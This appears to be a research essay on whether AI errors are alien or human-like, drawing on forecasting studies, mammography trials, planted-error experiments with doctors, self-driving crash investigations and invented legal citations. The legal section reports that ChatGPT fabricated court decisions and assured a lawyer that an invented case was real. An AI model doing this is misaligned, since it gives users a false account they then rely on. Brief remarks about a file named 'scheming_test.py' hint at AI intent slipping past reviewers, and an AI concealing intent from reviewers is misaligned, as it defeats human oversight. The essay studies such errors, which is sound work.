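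A high correlation doesn't show that forecasters share a bias, though. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The outcome is therefore part of every forecaster's error. Suppose two people make unrelated guesses that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses 0.04, so the correlation between the two people's errors is:

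0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

These two people share only the events they failed to predict. A correlation of 0.77 means that averaging the three models would improve accuracy only a little, but it doesn't show that the models are more alike than people are. Economists' errors also overlap, because a sudden recession surprises nearly everyone.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on the same images, as a fair comparison requires. The errors of two networks with different designs overlapped far more than those of two people, partly because both networks relied on texture. This supports the view that machines err together more than people do, but the evidence comes from older image networks. There seems to be no equally direct test of current language models and human experts.

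There are reasons to expect language models to share errors too. Human experts share textbooks and statistics, but they also learn from their own patients, teachers and mistakes, whereas thousands of offices may use identical copies of one model. Shared training data therefore probably causes more shared error than trends within a profession do, though nobody has measured the difference well.

### What a different partner can catch

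An AI system that makes mistakes on different cases than a person does can find what the person misses, even if it is no more accurate. The evidence for this is especially good in breast screening, where two radiologists often read each scan.

Two radiologists detect more cancers than one, but they miss many of the same ones. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in Denmark the first reader detected 63.7% of cancers and the two readers together detected 73.9%. If both readers had been equally accurate, erred independently and been able to order further tests alone, they would have detected about 87%. Part of the shortfall may come from arbitration, which settles disagreements and can overrule a reader's correct suspicion.

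*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared the cancers that radiologists and an AI system missed. At the same false-alarm rate, the AI detected 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist to read each scan detected 68.6%. But the AI gave its highest score, 10 out of 10, to 122 of 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. It gave a score below 10 to 69 of the 949 cancers that the radiologists had detected.

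The study's figures imply that about 9% of women without cancer also scored 10, so recalling everyone with that score would cause many false alarms. But 40% of the missed cancers scored 10, a much higher share, so the AI was picking up signs that the radiologists had overlooked or dismissed.

A large Swedish trial tested the combination in practice, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet in January as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk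 scans to two, and also advised the radiologists.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows come from a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, and the third from HealthDay (2026). Radiologists also had 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The trial established that interval cancers were no more common with AI, a weaker result than showing they were rarer.

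The trial is strong evidence that radiologists working with this AI detect more cancers without more false alarms. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the AI making different errors from the radiologists. The AI also directed the radiologists' effort towards risky scans and drew their attention to suspicious areas, which could help even if they and the AI tended to miss the same cancers.

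Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, more directly tested pairing a radiologist with AI instead of a second radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 1.00 to 1.09. The AI was therefore at least about as good a partner as a second radiologist.

### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

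Screening programmes can measure an AI's accuracy on past scans. A scientist deciding which experiment to run may have no such record, and this makes shared errors more of a problem. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model someone who makes a forecast, receives another from an AI and wants to combine the two. If they know exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in those forecasts helps. If they know only that the relation has some minimum strength, they can be sure of benefiting only when:

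shared error < minimum AI signal × human noise share

Shared error is the largest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors. The minimum AI signal is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The human noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's forecasts that is due to error.

For example, if the minimum signal is 0.5 and 30% of the variation in the person's forecasts is error, the shared error has to be below 0.15. For a better forecaster, with 10% error, the limit is 0.05. The more skilled the person, the less error the AI can share with them and still meet the condition. If the errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, the condition holds whenever the AI has some minimum signal.

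Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and GPT-5 errors, which was 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 is hard to interpret because actual outcomes inflate it, as they do Spiro's figure, and because both the human and GPT-5 forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time (squared errors of 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, compared with at most 0.25). A model may also copy human forecasts that appear in its training data or search results, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns.

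Byun and Wilder also tried to make the errors less alike by changing the instructions. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation. In that attempt, they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, and the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose by 23%, but the error of the combined forecast fell by 4%. This small gain shows that a less accurate model can contribute more to a combined forecast.

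Models can also influence people. If forecasters adopt a model's opinions, they become less useful as a check on it. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than the actual outcomes could explain. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence.

### Should developers make AI errors more human-like?

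Human-like errors are easier to anticipate, but people and machines that make similar errors catch fewer of each other's mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and all of the person's errors fall among 200 cases that look hard. A human-like AI also makes all its errors among those 200 cases, and shares 60 of them with the person. If the AI's errors are instead spread evenly over all 1,000 cases, only 20 fall among the hard ones, and the person would get 10 of those wrong too. If the person corrects an AI error whenever they would have got the case right themselves, 60 of the human-like AI's errors remain, compared with 10 of the other AI's.

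| AI system | Errors left if the person checks only the hard cases | Errors left if the person checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Errs on hard cases | 60 | 60 |
| Errs evenly across cases | 90 | 10 |

The human-like AI is safer when the person has time to check only the hard cases. If the person checks everything, the different AI is far safer, but checking everything takes five times as many checks and uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

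Schneier and Sanders suggest engineering language models to make more human-like mistakes. Organisations could then keep safeguards that already work, such as sending difficult cases to a senior colleague, and reviewers would know what to look for. This may be feasible, since researchers have made vision models more human-like by training them on people's judgments, which sometimes also made the models more accurate.

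Byun and Wilder argue instead that developers should train models to supply what people lack. Goel and colleagues also found that difference can help in training. When they trained a larger model on a smaller model's answers, the larger model improved more if the two had initially made different mistakes. Human-like models may also repeat human prejudices. On questions from before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters and Spiro's three models tended to overestimate the chance of an event on the same topics (a correlation of 0.87). But this comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

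The two proposals conflict less if developers distinguish which cases a system gets wrong from what its mistakes look like. The table covers only the first. A reviewer would gain most from a system that fails on different cases from people but makes mistakes that are easy to recognise. LeGris and colleagues found something close to this with grid puzzles. People and models failed on largely different puzzles, but the mistaken rules that could be reconstructed were often of the same kind.

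Nobody appears to have trained a model for this combination. The combination would also have to hold outside puzzles, where a system that fails in unexpected places may fail in unfamiliar ways too. The figure of 10 remaining errors assumes that the person recognises every AI mistake on a case they could have got right. But a reviewer who would never name a test file "scheming_test.py" might still miss that name in an AI's work.

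## Can people foresee and catch AI mistakes?

People can stop an AI mistake by predicting that the system will fail and keeping the task away from it, or by noticing the error afterwards. Someone who can do one can't always do the other. For example, proofreaders expect typing errors in every manuscript but still miss some. Any reader would notice a recipe at the end of a history essay, even though nobody would expect to find one there.

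### Judging a system by one answer

People see only a small sample of what an AI system can do, so they have to generalise from it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as law, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

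For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. BERT, a small language model trained on their judgments, predicted fairly well which pairs would lead people to change them, with a discrimination score of 0.81. It predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right one.

Models often don't behave as these generalisations lead people to expect. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that it would get the second right.

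Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be worse for its users. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people find easier than multivariable. Users of the first model discover its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

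To see whether this happens with real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. If b is the chance a person gives the model of being right, each question scores:

b if the model is right, or α(1 − b) if it is wrong

A larger α means a heavier penalty for mistakes. Each value of α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when they are at least α/(1 + α) confident in it, so an α of 99 means a threshold of 99%. The researchers then divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

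| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 90% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

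The table supports a weaker conclusion, that people were about equally poor at foreseeing the errors of all eight models. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong, and the eight models differ by only 0.013. People expected every model to get such questions right a little over 60% of the time. Because the score is an average, GPT-4's smaller number of mistakes doesn't improve it, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4's users would encounter more errors. The expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and someone who uses a model every day may know it much better.

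### Learning an unfamiliar pattern

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. For some participants the failures were always on the simplest diagrams, and for others always on the most complex. All participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

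The average bid fell from 27 cents after the tool made one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange behaviour if they can learn its pattern. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people know what to expect from it and rely on it without hesitation. The pattern in this experiment was easy to learn because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity. A language model's errors may be much harder to make sense of. Bids also measure only how much people rely on a tool, and someone can rely on it the right amount overall but still use it for the wrong tasks.

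### Predicting failure from a task's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) develops a more systematic way to find the pattern by measuring what each task requires. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study in which people often accepted models' wrong answers. *Nature* published the new work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

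The method uses 18 rubrics, which are written guides for scoring how much a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. Scores run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about someone's false belief might score 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for working with numbers.

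GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample of questions, its scores correlated on average at 0.86 with scores five people had agreed on.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models to measure their abilities on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that have no higher demand on another scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it would get about half of the questions at that level right, and more of the easier ones.

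Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands shows where it is likely to fail. In one of their illustrations, a system has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2:

| Ability | System's level | Question's demand | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 4 | No |
| C | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The system will probably fail because it lacks ability B, even though its total ability is well above the total demand. Someone who classed questions only as "easy" or "hard" would not foresee this.

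To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model. It learned from past results how the 18 demands and the chance of guessing the answer affect success. The table compares this approach with two methods that use only the wording of the question. The scores measure how well each method separates questions the language model gets right from those it gets wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models.

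| Prediction from | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, using a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, using averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels had their largest advantage on new benchmarks, where the simplest text method did no better than guessing. The predicted chances of success were also well calibrated there, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. But a score of 0.75 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the method gave the second a higher chance of success about a quarter of the time.

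Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, reports in its summary *ADeLe* a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This resembles GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88 in the 2025 version of the paper, but that score is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's score was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. For the reasoning model o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the test had too few questions hard enough to challenge such models. The same problem would arise with the strongest current systems, and a test of text questions is weak evidence about long tasks that agents carry out.

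Success can also be partly predicted from factors that have little to do with mental abilities. A multiple-choice question is easier to guess, for instance, and a model may have seen a common question during training. Zhou and colleagues expect such factors to account for an important part of the predictive power.

The results still change what it means to call an error alien, because a model's failure may surprise its supervisor and yet follow a rule that the supervisor could learn. The rule uses concepts people understand, such as logic and factual knowledge. People are misled because they assume a model has these abilities in the same balance as a person. But the study didn't test whether people could predict the models' failures by intuition, so it doesn't show how much better the method is than an experienced user's predictions.

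*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to predict when an AI system will fail matters more to employers than how often it fails. A coach who knows that a high jumper can clear up to two metres can predict that the jumper will fail at three. Knowing only that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts is much less useful, because it leaves out how high the bar was. A weaker AI system that fails only on identifiable kinds of work may therefore be easier to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people have to check all of the stronger system's work.

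Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to office work, using their own set of 18 abilities. Scoring the demands of every individual task was impractical, so 410 employees rated how important each ability was to an activity. The results can help an employer choose which uses to try first, but they don't show whether a system is good enough for any of them.

### How often people check

Even with good predictions, people would still have to check AI's work for errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US survey from May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

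About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. Some people said they checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system, and others said that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. The survey records what people say they do and doesn't measure how many errors they find.

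### What experts miss

Experiments with planted errors measure how often people catch AI mistakes, and most of the recent ones come from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the doctors missed each one. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

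Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

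Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases had faulty advice, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which bad advice was worse. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

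Even when people notice an error, they may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with the wrong ratings than with the right ones, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

### Do strange errors stand out?

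If alien errors look absurd, people should catch more of them than of ordinary errors. *EduPanel* provides some support for this. Its experts detected 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was wrong by two points, 41% when it was wrong by three and 55% when it was wrong by four.

Most doctors also caught a glaring error that nobody had planted. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a check of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is only one error, but *For the record*, a September 2026 review, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense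 in context, which may have helped the reviewers.

People worry that fluent, confident writing hides AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in medical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. It also describes an experiment that suggests people can be misled without fluent writing. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

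Omissions are another kind of error that people easily miss, because a reviewer has to think of what should be there. They are also hard for AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that AI reviewers missed seven of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all seven were omissions. Some omissions matter little, though. The audit of emergency notes found six omissions, and doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

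Whether an error is alien is therefore a separate question from whether it is easy to see. A chess player would notice at once that it can't be White's turn while Black is in check, but someone who doesn't play would see an ordinary board. The file name "scheming_test.py" looks like good practice unless the reviewer considers who might read it. In both cases, catching the error depends on what the reviewer knows and thinks to look for. Consistent with this, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, which they could compare with what they already knew.

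In the experiments with planted errors, researchers chose the errors, which are therefore likely to be ones that a person would think of. Experts missed many of these plausible mistakes, but we can't infer from this how many alien ones they would miss.

The mix of errors also changes as systems improve. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of absurd errors and 30% of plausible ones, and developers remove the absurd errors first because users complain about them.

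| System | Absurd errors | Plausible errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 20 | 80% | 24 |
| Newer | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |

The newer system lets fewer errors through, so it is safer overall. But its reviewers miss half of the errors, up from a fifth with the older system, and they will overestimate their vigilance if they judge it by their earlier record.

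## What do real accidents and mistakes look like?

In experiments with planted errors, researchers choose which errors there are to find. Real accidents and mistakes avoid that problem, but most are neither thoroughly investigated nor fairly compared with human performance. Driving is an exception, because investigators have reconstructed some self-driving car crashes second by second, and several studies have compared robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities. Little evidence from other uses of AI is as good, apart from trials like the Swedish one in breast screening.

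### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman and what path it predicted for her.

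| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
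| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it usually treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, so they programmed a one-second delay in which the operator could take over. They also programmed the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just soften it. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

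An attentive driver would probably have stopped. The woman was about 350 feet away when the sensors first detected her, with nothing blocking the view. In a later test under the same street lighting, a police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet. The car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second, and police calculated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. If a driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance would have been:

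1.5 × 19.8 + 19.8² / (2 × 9) = 51 metres, or about 170 feet

A human driver might also have been unsure at first whether the shape was a person or a bicycle, but would still have seen it moving across the road. Losing track of an object's movement because its label changed is an alien error.

But the error had ordinary human causes. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated the crash with that braking turned on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements and assuming perfect sensors. The braking avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in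 the other three.

The operator's mistake was even more familiar. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Sorted by probable cause, this accident would therefore count as human error, although the software's failure was much stranger.

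Uber's earlier accidents gave little warning. Its self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Someone estimating the risk from that record would have worried mainly about rear-end collisions.

### A dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi then hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. Moments later it pulled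 over at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. In a recall notice the month after the crash, Cruise explained that the software had classified the impact as a side collision, so it moved the car out of the way instead of keeping it still.

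Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision. The software applied this rule in a situation where it did harm, which resembles what Reason calls a rule-based mistake. The error is alien because the software misclassified the collision. Human drivers have also dragged people, sometimes because they panicked or could not see under a large vehicle. But a driver who had just watched a woman land in front of the car would hardly mistake the crash for a minor side collision.

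In both accidents, the system detected the person and then lost information that any attentive driver would have kept. Poor sensing was not the main problem in either case, and better sensing is one of the main advantages people expect from a self-driving car.

### Fewer crashes and a different mix

Two accidents can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. The best evidence on frequency is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it publishes how far its cars drive.

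*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read every report and counted only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

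*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Human Progress reports that it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 93% fewer involving only one vehicle. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

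| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Across all crash types, including those left out of the table, Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's total but 17% of the human total.

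This different mix is weak evidence of alien errors, because the driver behind usually causes a rear-end crash. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car hit another vehicle twice and was hit from behind 13 times. They judged that Waymo was probably not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. Even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit from behind, so as a company removes its own cars' errors, other drivers will cause a larger share of the remaining crashes.

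Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern among all US operators that report crashes, not just Waymo. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require knowing how far the cars drove. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle.

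The human average in these comparisons includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. None of this is likely to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but it makes the exact figure uncertain.

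Fatal crashes are harder to compare because they are so rare. Teoh and colleagues found none involving Waymo, but human drivers had 4,895 in about 222 billion miles, or only about one per 50 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

### Recalls for odd behaviour

Crash totals also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo has issued several recalls since late 2025 to correct such behaviour in its software.

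The December 2025 recall concerned school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on before the lights went off. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, including five after Waymo had written to reassure the district about software updates.

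The later fix may not have worked either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo says it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA's query dates from November 2026. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

Other recalls followed in 2026:

- In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) stated that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.
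- In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.
- In November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of cars as 4,488.

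Days before the November recalls, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three of the cars drove into construction zones on separate occasions, and that another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

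Human drivers make some of these mistakes too. A yearly survey of US bus drivers suggests that motorists illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. People also drive into floodwater, sometimes fatally. Driving into closed construction lanes and ignoring police hand signals are better candidates for alien errors, because a sober person with such a good crash record would rarely do either.

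The recalls also show that Waymo's cars share errors. A software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas one motorist passing a school bus is little evidence that the next one will. A successful fix corrects all the cars, but they can all keep the fault if the fix fails.

A lower crash total can therefore include new kinds of failure. Even if all 182 of Waymo's injury crashes had been of kinds that people never cause, the total would still have been 82% below the human one. The total matters most to someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi, but the kind of failure also matters to police and road crews, who have to know what the next car will do.

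### An invented case and a wrong sign

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers suing an airline submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them $5,000.

Many similar cases followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and by the end of 2025 it contained more than 500. That number doesn't measure how often AI systems invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings they helped to write or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

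Lawyers have always made citation mistakes, such as giving the wrong page, relying on an overturned decision, or overstating what a case supports. But a lawyer who made up a whole judgment would normally be committing fraud, so an AI that invents a case by mistake is making an alien kind of error. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess that partly explains these errors.

They are also easy to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case. The lawyers in New York had learned from human error to check for other kinds of mistakes. They had no habit of checking whether a case existed, because an honest colleague would not have made one up.

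The other mistake was a sign error in mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of the error, Retraction Watch reported. Sign errors, such as writing a plus instead of a minus, are among the most common slips in mathematics, and mathematicians have long had ways to catch them, such as repeating the calculation or trying a simple case.

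The three withdrawals out of 722 include only problems that came to light in a day, so they don't give an error rate. The cause of a familiar kind of error may also have differed from the usual human causes, since people often drop a sign because they are tired or rushed. Still, the example shows that a system able to produce new mathematics can make a very ordinary mistake.

Two examples aren't enough to show that AI errors became more humanlike over the three-plus years between the chatbot in the legal case and the model that wrote the manuscripts. Lawyers were still submitting invented citations long after 2023.

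### What gets into the record

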